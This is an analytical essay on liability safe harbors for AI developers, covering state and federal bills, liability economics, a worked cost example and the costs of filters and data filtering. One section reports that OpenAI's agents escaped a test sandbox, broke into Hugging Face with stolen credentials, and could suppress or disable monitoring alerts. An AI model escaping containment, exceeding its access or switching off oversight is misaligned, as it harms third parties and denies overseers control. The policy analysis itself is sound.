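Illinois Senate Bill 3444 covered much larger harms. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. It would have protected developers of frontier models, the most powerful and expensive ones, from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to result from certain causes, such as a chemical or biological weapon that the model helped create, or conduct by the model itself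 that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report with the results of its risk assessments, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), instead of publishing these documents, the developer could agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements or sign a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had sought something similar the year before, when its chief global affairs officer wrote to California's governor about state compliance (Lehane, 2025, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A company that already followed the European rules could have obtained the Illinois shield at almost no extra cost.

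Under the threshold, the law would oddly require less care to prevent the worst disasters, where a developer's limited wealth already weakens its incentive to be careful. If a developer carelessly released a model that helped an attacker kill 20 people, the families could sue for negligence, but if the model helped kill 200, they would have to prove recklessness, which generally means that the developer consciously disregarded a serious risk.

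Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, made a related objection in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). For highly dangerous activities, the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind. A company that blasts rock with dynamite, for instance, can owe damages however careful it was. Courts have not settled whether building a frontier model counts as such an activity, but SB 3444 would have moved developers to the opposite extreme. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

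Recklessness also depends on what the developer knew, so the required report could become evidence against the developer, as internal research did in the social media cases. That gives developers a reason to write vague reports.

#### The companies change sides

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis reported that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261. SB 3261 would have required public plans for safety and child protection, and made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

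OpenAI's position drew harsh criticism. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". By mid-May, OpenAI appeared to be backtracking in written testimony to the Illinois Senate, according to the newsletter Transformer (quoted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company may have sensed a change in the politics of AI regulation. On May 22, the Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments committee, where Illinois bills go when they miss a deadline.

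Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, that month, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). OpenAI called it one of the strongest laws of its kind, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

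Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from January 2028. The auditors check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments (Faegre Drinker, 2026), so a company with modest commitments can pass easily. California and New York have similar transparency laws but do not require audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

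OpenAI gave up the liability shield but accepted little new exposure to private lawsuits. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, and the law expressly bars private suits under it, Wilson Sonsini notes. A person injured by a careless developer could still bring an ordinary negligence suit and use a bad audit as evidence.

### Certification by independent bodies

A developer could ask an outside expert to judge its product instead of publishing its own safety report. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was the best-known attempt to tie legal protection to such a judgment. Under its early versions, the state attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI products. A developer would be protected from claims for personal injury or property damage if its product was certified when the harm occurred. The certifier would set standards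 and withdraw certification from products that no longer met them.

Participation would be voluntary. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that other states could copy the idea, making it national without federal action, according to the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*.

Certification can reward training in a way a statute usually can't, because a certifier could test a model thousands of times before release and refuse a certificate until the results improved. The certifier could update its tests each year without waiting for a legislature. The main danger is that developers may choose the most lenient certifier, since certifiers compete for customers. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities and many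 worthless ones received top grades.

#### The FRONTIER Act protects the inspector

U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, uses a similar kind of inspector. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it, much as in Illinois. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough.

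The verifier would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The test of adequacy is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as courts weigh a product's design. The verifier could therefore recommend retraining, a filter or a restriction on access, whichever it thought would work. A developer that ignored its duties could owe up to $1 million a day.

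The bill's immunity clause protects the verifier rather than the developer. If a model caused a catastrophe after a licensed verifier had assessed it, victims could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct that led to death or serious physical injury. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the verifier had had a chance to seek dismissal. A verifier that had followed its legal obligations could not be found to have committed willful misconduct.

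The clause does not mention the developer, and the bill leaves states free to enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so a victim could still sue the developer for negligence or a defective product. A favorable assessment would help the developer's defense, but a recommendation the developer did not follow would be strong evidence for the plaintiff.

There is a reasonable case for protecting the verifier, because few firms would inspect frontier models if one mistake could leave them owing billions of dollars. But a verifier that the developer pays and victims can't sue has less reason to be strict. To counter this, the bill lets the government revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequate, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

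The bill would also bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks, which would displace much of the Illinois audit law. That clause would probably not block a state liability shield like SB 3444, because a shield imposes no duty. But SB 3444 itself would have lapsed once federal law set overlapping requirements.

### The defense already in force in Texas

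Texas's AI statute protects companies that discover their own violations, for example through user feedback or red-team testing. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review must also substantially comply with the generative AI guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with a comparable framework. Lawyers often describe this as a defense for companies that follow a recognized risk framework, which leaves out the requirement that the company discover the violation.

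NIST's guidance contains more than 200 suggested actions, from documenting the sources of training data to planning how to shut a system down. It does not set pass marks, so "substantial" compliance will be hard to judge. The defense applies only to suits by the state attorney general under that statute, so a developer could not use it against a family suing for negligence. The statute mostly prohibits intentional wrongs, such as building a system to incite self-harm.

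| Measure | Who gets protection | From which claims | Condition | What forfeits it | Control it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Developers of tools that professionals use | Errors in work for a client | Model card, model specification and guide to known limits | Recklessness or willful misconduct; a missing update that causes harm | Disclosure, with the professional as the check |
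| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of frontier models | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Safety protocol and transparency report, or a substitute | Intent or recklessness | Disclosure |
| California SB 813 (early versions) | Developers of certified products | Personal injury and property damage | A certificate at the time of the injury | Loss of the certificate before the injury | Whatever the certifier requires, possibly training |
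| Texas statute | Companies that the attorney general sues | Violations of that statute | Discovery through feedback, testing or a framework-based review | For the review route, not following the framework | Testing and internal review |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, not developers | Catastrophic harm from models they assessed | A license at the time of the assessment | Willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures | No direct reward for the developer |

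### Do clear conditions encourage safety or paperwork?

The case for a safe harbor in the RISE Act's findings is that uncertainty about who pays for an AI error impedes the responsible use of AI in medicine, law and other professions. A hospital may avoid a useful tool because its lawyers can't predict who will be liable. A developer deciding whether to spend $50 million on testing doesn't know whether a jury will consider that enough. A clear rule lets both plan and makes it easier for a small developer to get insurance.

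Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom OpenAI hired in 2026, has said that the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to unite behind is a federal standard that shields developers from most liability.

The legal certainty of a safe harbor encourages investment in safety only if the safe harbor requires that investment. In Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5 billion, basic measures leave an expected loss of $50 million, and better ones cost another $40 million. If a safe harbor required the better measures, the developer would probably buy them. If it required only a $1 million report, the developer could publish the report and skip the better measures, and would have less legal reason to be careful than under ordinary negligence law.

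The copyright safe harbor supports this worry, since it rewarded hosts for processing takedown requests but not for filtering. Temu's generic risk assessment shows that a required document can have little substance. The European Commission could fine Temu for it, but SB 3444 gave no regulator comparable power to reject a bad report. A court would probably have examined the documents only when the developer invoked the liability protection, after at least 100 people had been hurt or $1 billion of property destroyed.

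Published documents still have some value because researchers can compare them, customers can use them to choose between products, and a false statement can be the basis for a consumer protection suit. The RISE Act expressly preserves state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. But a developer can weaken these checks by filling its model card with general statements, unless someone has the power to demand a better one.

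Certification seems the most promising condition because someone other than the developer judges the product before it hurts anyone. It is also the least tested, and nobody knows whether enough competent certifiers exist or whether they would stay independent of a few very rich customers.

### The White House and misuse by other people

The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on March 20, 2026, proposes that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Texas already has a version of this rule in its statute, which does not make a company liable for someone else's prohibited use of its system. The framework also asks Congress for a single national standard that would override conflicting state rules on AI development but leave state laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety in place.

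The principle is easy to apply at the extremes. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a scam email, the fraudster is to blame. If a chatbot encourages its user to commit suicide, there may be no third party to blame. Many cases fall in between. When a man asks Grok to undress a stranger's photograph, he may be breaking the law, but a filter might have stopped him. It is unclear whether a state that penalizes the missing filter is regulating the product's design or punishing the developer for someone else's crime.

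*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) is mainly about that boundary. Tran expects a specific requirement, such as California's crisis protocols for companion chatbots, to survive. A broader duty to monitor users continually and adapt the safeguards would be easier to attack as liability for users' conduct. Legislatures might respond by writing only narrow rules. If she is right, the White House position would favor fixed, visible controls over safeguards that improve as people find ways around them.

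Like Section 230, the protection would be unconditional for the claims it covers, so it would give developers no legal reason to prevent misuse. Unlike in Section 230 cases, the developer's own product may have carried out most of the misuse.

### Proposals that would add liability

The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, or breach of an express promise about the product. A plaintiff could point to any feasible safer design, so developers would have reason to use whichever control prevented the most harm at a reasonable cost. The bill would also limit developers' ability to make users waive their rights through contract terms.

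Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft goes further by combining similar product liability claims with a duty of care for developers and the repeal of Section 230. In return, it would override some state AI laws, which benefits the industry. In June 2026 she was negotiating with the White House over a package that would trade protections for children and against deepfakes for some form of preemption, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Repealing Section 230 would matter less to chatbot developers than to platforms, because the statute probably does not protect text that a model writes.

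In the autumn, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, and the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks the same day, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.

Some Republicans want more liability too. A bipartisan group of senators has called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's Republican attorney general has proposed heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. Both proposals conflict with the White House's position on misuse.

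Senate leaders were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

In the Senate talks, "duty of care" meant that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Unlike the duty of care in negligence law, this duty would not necessarily give injured people a right to sue. Victims could end up with fewer rights than they have now if a bill created this duty but also blocked state lawsuits. If the bill left those lawsuits alone, developers would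 answer to a regulator and could still face jury trials.

### California's suit over what OpenAI's agents did

The RISE Act and the defamation and copyright rules assume that the harm comes from what a model writes or draws. AI agents can also cause harm through their actions, because they can run commands and use tools with little human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills.

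California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days. Bonta's central argument, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), is that the company's lack of safeguards led to the break-in. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

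Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights shared by the community, and that the company misled people about its safety. Neither claim relies on a statute written for AI. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but publicly disclosed only 27.

California's Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against both OpenAI defendants, the total would be only $400,000, but it would be far larger if the court counted every person who read a misleading claim. The court order Bonta wants to force OpenAI to change its practices probably matters more. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces this challenge, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026,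 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

#### How the proposals would apply

None of the proposed safe harbors fits this case well. Under the RISE Act, an "action" counts as an error only if it is false, misleading or incomplete, or if the product fails at a task it claims to perform. A successful break-in meets none of these conditions. The case also lacks a professional serving a client, which the Act requires.

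SB 3444 covered actions by a model that would be crimes if a person committed them, but only above its threshold. The Hugging Face attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage. If a similar attack had shut down a power grid, the bill would have protected a developer with the required documents from damages claims unless the developer had been reckless. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, which is the kind of fact a plaintiff would need to prove recklessness.

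The White House principle would not obviously help OpenAI, because no third party misused the model. OpenAI was running its own agents on its own test. It would also struggle to blame the agents, because California bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

Of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act seems to deal best with agents. It covers a developer's internal use of models as well as their release, and its list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight. A developer would have to report a loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. That would make it harder for developers to disclose only some incidents, at least to the government.

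#### Which control should a safe harbor reward?

Developers need to limit what an agent can reach, using controls such as a sandbox, restricted internet access and limited credentials, and they need monitoring that can stop it. Filtering text is not enough, because the same command to log in to a server may be harmless with permission but a crime with stolen credentials. OpenAI said it was tightening its isolation, internet restrictions and monitoring after the attack. Fixing a system afterward can close the route an agent used, but it can't make copied data secret again.

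A legislature could make these controls conditions of a safe harbor, but requiring that they exist would not be enough. OpenAI had a sandbox, and the agents escaped from it. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI later disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A condition that a company "maintain a monitoring system" might protect a developer whose agents had switched the system off. A better condition would require that outsiders regularly try to defeat the controls, and would make protection depend on the results and on whether the developer promptly fixes the weaknesses they find. Training would still matter, because an agent that does not try to escape is less likely to exploit an undiscovered weakness in the sandbox.

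In August, after the attack, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, the state's frontier AI transparency law, which the company had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 does not give developers immunity, so complying with it would not have prevented Bonta's suit. Its required disclosures can even help the state, because prosecutors can compare a company's published safety practices with what it actually did.

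## How the form of the rule moves spending: the cases compared and a worked example

Legislators writing conditions into an AI safe harbor can study how companies responded to earlier rules. The fourth column of this table lists the controls companies expanded under each regime, although commercial pressure sometimes explains the change better than the law does.

| Regime | Condition for protection | Background liability, or fines | Control that grew | Side effect |
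|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US) | None | Potentially large, but barred for most claims over users' posts | Filters for content that drives advertisers away | No legal reason to help victims who are not customers |
| Section 512 (US copyright) | Takedown after a notice, and a policy on repeat infringers | Very strong until *Cox v. Sony* in 2026 | Takedown desks, and Content ID at YouTube | Mistaken notices, and a reason not to look for infringing uploads |
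| Article 17 (EU copyright) | Best efforts to license works and keep unlicensed ones off the site | Strong | Upload filters | Risk to parody and quotation |
| NetzDG (Germany) | A duty, not a safe harbor: removal of obvious cases within 24 hours | Fines for systematic failures | Complaint handling | Deletion of lawful posts, in disputed amounts |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Removal protects a host; risk assessment earns no extra protection | Fines of up to 6% of revenue | Risk assessments | Assessments with little substance, as at Temu |
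| Defamation by chatbots (US) | Probably none available | Uncertain | Warnings and name blocks | Loss of true information along with false |
| Copyright in AI outputs (US) | None in statute, though Microsoft's contract requires filters | Strong for pirated training data, less so for outputs | Output filters | Near copies still get through |
| Suicide and self-harm suits (US) | None | Possibly strong, but unsettled | Retraining, age limits, parental controls | Internal safety research becomes evidence |
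| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | A duty: removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Civil penalties, but no suits by victims | Removal processes | A new request for every variation of an image |
| China's 2023 measures | No immunity, but a completed safety filing helps in court | Small awards, though regulators can suspend a service | Data cleaning, retraining and filters | Political censorship |

Companies mostly built what the rules required. The main exceptions are Content ID and the filters that platforms run under Section 230, which no American statute required but which made commercial sense. Retraining appears in only two rows: the American suicide suits, which involve no safe harbor, and China, where the regulator can order a correction. This is weak evidence that safe harbors discourage training, because social networks had no chatbot to retrain and none of these regimes makes good training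 a condition of immunity. But economic theory gives some reasons to expect the same pattern.

### Liability, regulation and gatekeepers

In theory, a company that pays for all the harm it causes will take the right amount of care. Steven Shavell analyzed the case where it pays for only part of the harm in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Suppose a company spends x on care, which leaves a probability a(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. Society does best when x + a(x)·h is as small as possible. At that point, one more dollar of care would prevent one dollar of expected harm.

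The company instead minimizes x + a(x)·q·min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is the company's wealth. If victims sue 80% of the time and a company with $5 billion causes $20 billion of harm, it expects to pay $4 billion, or 20 cents per dollar of harm, so it spends too little on care.

A regulator can require a fixed level of care, which affects even a company that nobody would sue. But the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so in Shavell's model it sets a single standard that suits the average one. Safe companies then spend too much and dangerous companies too little. Shavell finds that combining the standard with liability is often best. The standard serves as a minimum, and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. If victims rarely sue or companies have very little money, however, liability adds nothing, and only the standard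 leads companies to take care.

Under a safe harbor, a company that meets the standard no longer pays for harm, so it has no legal reason to exceed the standard. The most dangerous companies reduce their care the most, because they would otherwise have taken the most care. But a safe harbor can be cheap to run, and administrative cost is one of the four factors that Shavell (1984) uses to compare liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*.

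Shavell's company causes the accident itself, whereas the developer of an image generator may only have failed to stop a user. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for people who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant whose client is committing fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions under which Kraakman thought such liability made sense:

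- practicable penalties can't deter the wrongdoers, and the misconduct is serious;
- the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in;
- the gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have;
- the law can induce it to do so at a reasonable cost.

Sexual deepfakes meet the first two conditions fairly well, because the users are numerous and hard to identify, and the victims are often not customers. The third condition is doubtful, since a user whom Grok refuses can download another image generator. But many people who tagged Grok under a stranger's photograph would probably not have done that. The framework fits defamation and suicide cases less well, because there may be no other wrongdoer to stop.

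Kraakman also distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who monitor a client over a long relationship. A filter that blocks requests for nude images works like a bouncer, while noticing over several months that a user is becoming suicidal is more like chaperoning. Safe harbor conditions that a judge can check quickly will tend to reward simple controls like the filter.

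#### How much should a gatekeeper owe?

Full liability can be excessive for a gatekeeper. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that earns a fee each time a firm, such as an advertiser, reaches a user. Some firms are harmful, and the platform can spend money to detect and block them. The platform doesn't need to be liable if the firms can pay for all the harm they cause. Otherwise, liability gives it a reason to block harmful firms or raise its fee until they leave.

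Suppose an advertisement for a risky diet supplement earns the seller $10, pays the platform $4 and causes $12 of expected harm. The seller has no assets. Without liability, the platform would lose $4 by blocking the advertisement, so it doesn't look for it. Blocking it is worth $2 to society, because it prevents $12 of harm but gives up the $10 the advertisement earns. A platform that is liable for all $12 gains $8 by blocking it, and will therefore spend too much on finding such advertisements. Liability of $6 would reduce its gain to the correct $2. The cause is the same in Wu's account of message boards, where the intermediary ignores most of the value of what it removes.

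Hua and Spier also consider shops and marketplaces, where users choose whether to buy. If users can see how much effort the platform makes, and suffer all the harm themselves, they will pay less on a careless platform and liability becomes unnecessary. Chatbots rarely meet either condition, because customers can't see how well a developer trained its model and the person a chatbot defames may never have used it. In *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025), Spier and Van Loo argue that economics no longer justifies a broad shield from liability for platforms, partly because platforms can now monitor automatically.

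#### Rewarding what a court can measure

A reward for one task can also make people neglect another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers paid according to their students' test scores, who have reason to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, so a higher reward for one draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

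A safe harbor that requires a filter is like paying teachers by test scores. The developer's engineers will work on the filter, which a court can see, and may neglect the hidden work of training the model. The comparison is inexact because a developer can hire more engineers, while a teacher can't lengthen the day. But experienced safety researchers are hard to find, and a manager has little reason to assign them to work that doesn't help the developer qualify for protection.

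Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A similar split could work for AI. A deployer that rents a model could earn protection by running filters, while the developer remained liable for harms that better training would have prevented. Microsoft's copyright promise already divides the work roughly this way.

### A worked example

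An invented example can show how much the choice of condition matters. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year. Without controls, a chatbot causes 20 in harm. Its developer can use any combination of three controls.

| Control | Cost to the developer | Share of harm that remains | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 40% | None |
| Filter | 1 | 50% | 1, in lost answers |
| Repair after complaints | 0.5 | 80% | None |

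The effects multiply, so training and a filter together leave 40% of 50%, which is 20% of the original harm, or 4. The developer chooses the combination that minimizes its spending on controls plus p times the remaining harm. Here p is the share of the harm the developer expects to pay for, which is 0 inside a safe harbor. In Shavell's terms, p combines the chance of a lawsuit with the company's ability to pay.

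Without a safe harbor, the developer does nothing if p is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.25 it installs the filter, and between 0.25 and 0.625 it adds repair. It pays for training only if p is above 0.625. Training is the most effective and most expensive of the three controls, but the cheaper two reduce its value. It prevents harm of 12 on its own but only 4.8 once the filter and repair are in place, and it costs 3 in both cases.

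The next table compares the rules. "Total cost" is the cost to everyone, including the controls, the remaining harm and the answers users lose.

| Rule | What the developer does | Cost to the developer | Remaining harm | Total cost | Developer seeks protection if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Liability with p = 0.2 | Filter | 3 | 10 | 12 | – |
| Full liability (p = 1) | All three | 7.7 | 3.2 | 8.7 | – |
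| Safe harbor for repair | Repair | 0.5 | 16 | 16.5 | 0.025 |
| Safe harbor for a filter | Filter | 1 | 10 | 12 | 0.05 |
| Safe harbor for documents costing 0.2 | Documents | 0.2 | 20 | 20.2 | 0.01 |
| Safe harbor for audited harm of 5 or less | Training and filter | 4 | 4 | 9 | 0.31 |

A safe harbor can make people less safe than ordinary liability would, even when that liability is weak. At p = 0.2, the developer would install a filter without a safe harbor, and harm would be 10. With a safe harbor for publishing documents, the developer drops the filter and harm rises to 20. A safe harbor for repair raises harm from 10 to 16.

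The safe harbor for a filter has a more mixed effect. At p = 0.2 it changes none of the developer's controls, but victims lose the 2 they would have received in compensation. It does some good when p is between 0.05 and 0.1, because the developer would otherwise have done nothing. Under full liability, it leads the developer to abandon training and repair, which raises harm from 3.2 to 10.

A rebuttable presumption lowers p without eliminating liability. If running a filter reduced p from 1 to 0.4, the developer would keep the filter and add repair. Harm would then be 8, more than under full liability but less than under the safe harbor for a filter.

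The audited safe harbor is the only one that leads the developer to invest in training, and it lets the developer choose how to reach the target. It works best when p is between about 0.31 and 0.625, where it cuts the harm from 8 to 4. But a developer with p = 0.2 will ignore it, because qualifying costs 4 and staying outside costs 3. A legislature could change that by fining developers that miss the target. Any fine above 1 would be enough in this case, but the rule would then work partly as regulation.

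#### A more dangerous developer

A fixed condition does more damage when the product is more dangerous. Suppose a second developer has the same controls at the same prices, but its chatbot is used more widely and would cause harm of 100 without controls. Even at p = 0.2, liability leads this developer to use all three controls, and harm falls to 16. If a filter alone earned it full protection, it would use only the filter, and harm would be 50. This is the problem Shavell identified with uniform standards, and the safe harbor makes it worse by removing the liability that could have corrected it.

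### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

**Reputation.** The example assumes that a developer inside a safe harbor doesn't care about harm. Suppose instead that bad publicity costs it 15 cents for every dollar of harm, regardless of the law. Under immunity, it would install a filter. Under the safe harbor for repair, it would add a filter to the required repairs, cutting the remaining harm from 16 to 8. Platforms did something similar under Section 230 when advertisers complained about extremist videos. But the 15-cent figure won't apply when the victim is not a customer, as in many deepfake cases.

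**Insolvency.** An average harm of $20 million a year could come from many small injuries or from one rare disaster, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion could pay for only a quarter of such a disaster, so p could not exceed 0.25 even if every victim sued and won. That is too low to make training worth its cost in the example or to make the audited safe harbor attractive. This is a serious weakness of any voluntary safe harbor for catastrophic risks. A mandatory standard does not depend on the company's wealth in this way.

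**Gaming.** Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. A developer can do much the same by training its model on questions that resemble the auditor's. Suppose this costs 1 and makes a product with only a filter appear to cause harm of 5 when it actually causes 10. The developer could then spend 2 instead of 4 to qualify for protection, and would do so at any p above 0.1. An auditor can make this harder by writing new questions for each audit and studying real complaints. But many harms never lead to a complaint, so even a diligent auditor can only estimate the true harm.

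Training and filters may miss the same cases, such as a question that is dangerous only because of something the user wrote a week earlier. If the two together left 35% of the harm instead of 20%, the harm would be 5.6 even with repair added, so no developer could qualify for the audited safe harbor.

Full liability also stops giving the best result. The developer now prefers a filter and repair, which cost it 9.5 in total, to training and repair, which cost it 9.9. Society would prefer training and repair, because the filter also deprives users of answers worth 1, a loss the developer doesn't bear. So even a developer that pays for every injury can rely too much on filters.

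If training and the filter instead covered each other's weaknesses and together left only 10% of the harm, the developer would start to train at a p of about 0.42 rather than 0.625. The overlap between controls therefore matters as much as how well each one works alone, but developers seldom publish information about it.

### What filters actually cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one type of filter, a classifier used mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains these classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19.

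*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less computation. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, takes as input the calculations the chatbot already makes as it writes. The probe needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per word than a small separate model would. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to determine whether to stop the answer.

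The new system needed 3.5% of the extra computation that the previous generation did. If the older system still added about 23.7%, the new one adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot. In a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. The improvement is smaller than a comparison with the original 0.38% suggests, because the older design flagged only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues measured it again.

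At the new rate, a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would refuse about 500 of them, and some of those refusals would be correct. A filter that wrongly stopped 1% of answers would refuse about 10,000. Over-blocking therefore seems a much smaller problem for weapons than for many other subjects.

These figures weaken the case for a safe harbor that rewards filters against weapons. If the filter in the worked example cost 0.2 instead of 1, the developer would install it at any p above 0.02, even without a safe harbor. Training would still require a p above 0.625, so the cheaper filter would not solve the harder problem of getting the developer to do the training.

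The costs may be higher for other harms. A classifier can often recognize weapon-making instructions from the exchange alone. Recognizing defamation requires determining whether an accusation is true, and protecting a suicidal user may require considering months of conversation. A developer that can't build an accurate filter may block the whole subject, which Henderson and colleagues worry could happen with defamation.

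### Open-weight models

Filters offer little protection for open-weight models, because users can remove them and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model, more than 3 million times a month.

That leaves training. The usual kind teaches a finished model to refuse, but users can easily undo it. A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

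#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on knowledge of weapons-related biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed the relevant documents from the training data for some of them. A list of suspicious terms flagged about 8% of the documents. In the more selective version, a classifier then screened those documents and returned the harmless ones to the data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

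To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. The models still performed much worse on questions about the subject than an unfiltered model. Older safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

This resistance is weaker than it may sound. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to create, even though its contents were fairly harmless. A state or a well-funded group could afford that, unlike most individuals.

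The filtered models could also use dangerous information if a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. Circuit-breaking, which disrupts how a finished model processes text on a forbidden subject, made the filtered models much worse at using such information. Each method made up for some of the other's weaknesses, but none of the defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

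Filtering has another limitation that matters more for most of the lawsuits over AI outputs so far. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A chatbot doesn't need specialized knowledge to encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts or make up a criminal accusation, so removing documents would probably do little to prevent either.

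#### Newer results

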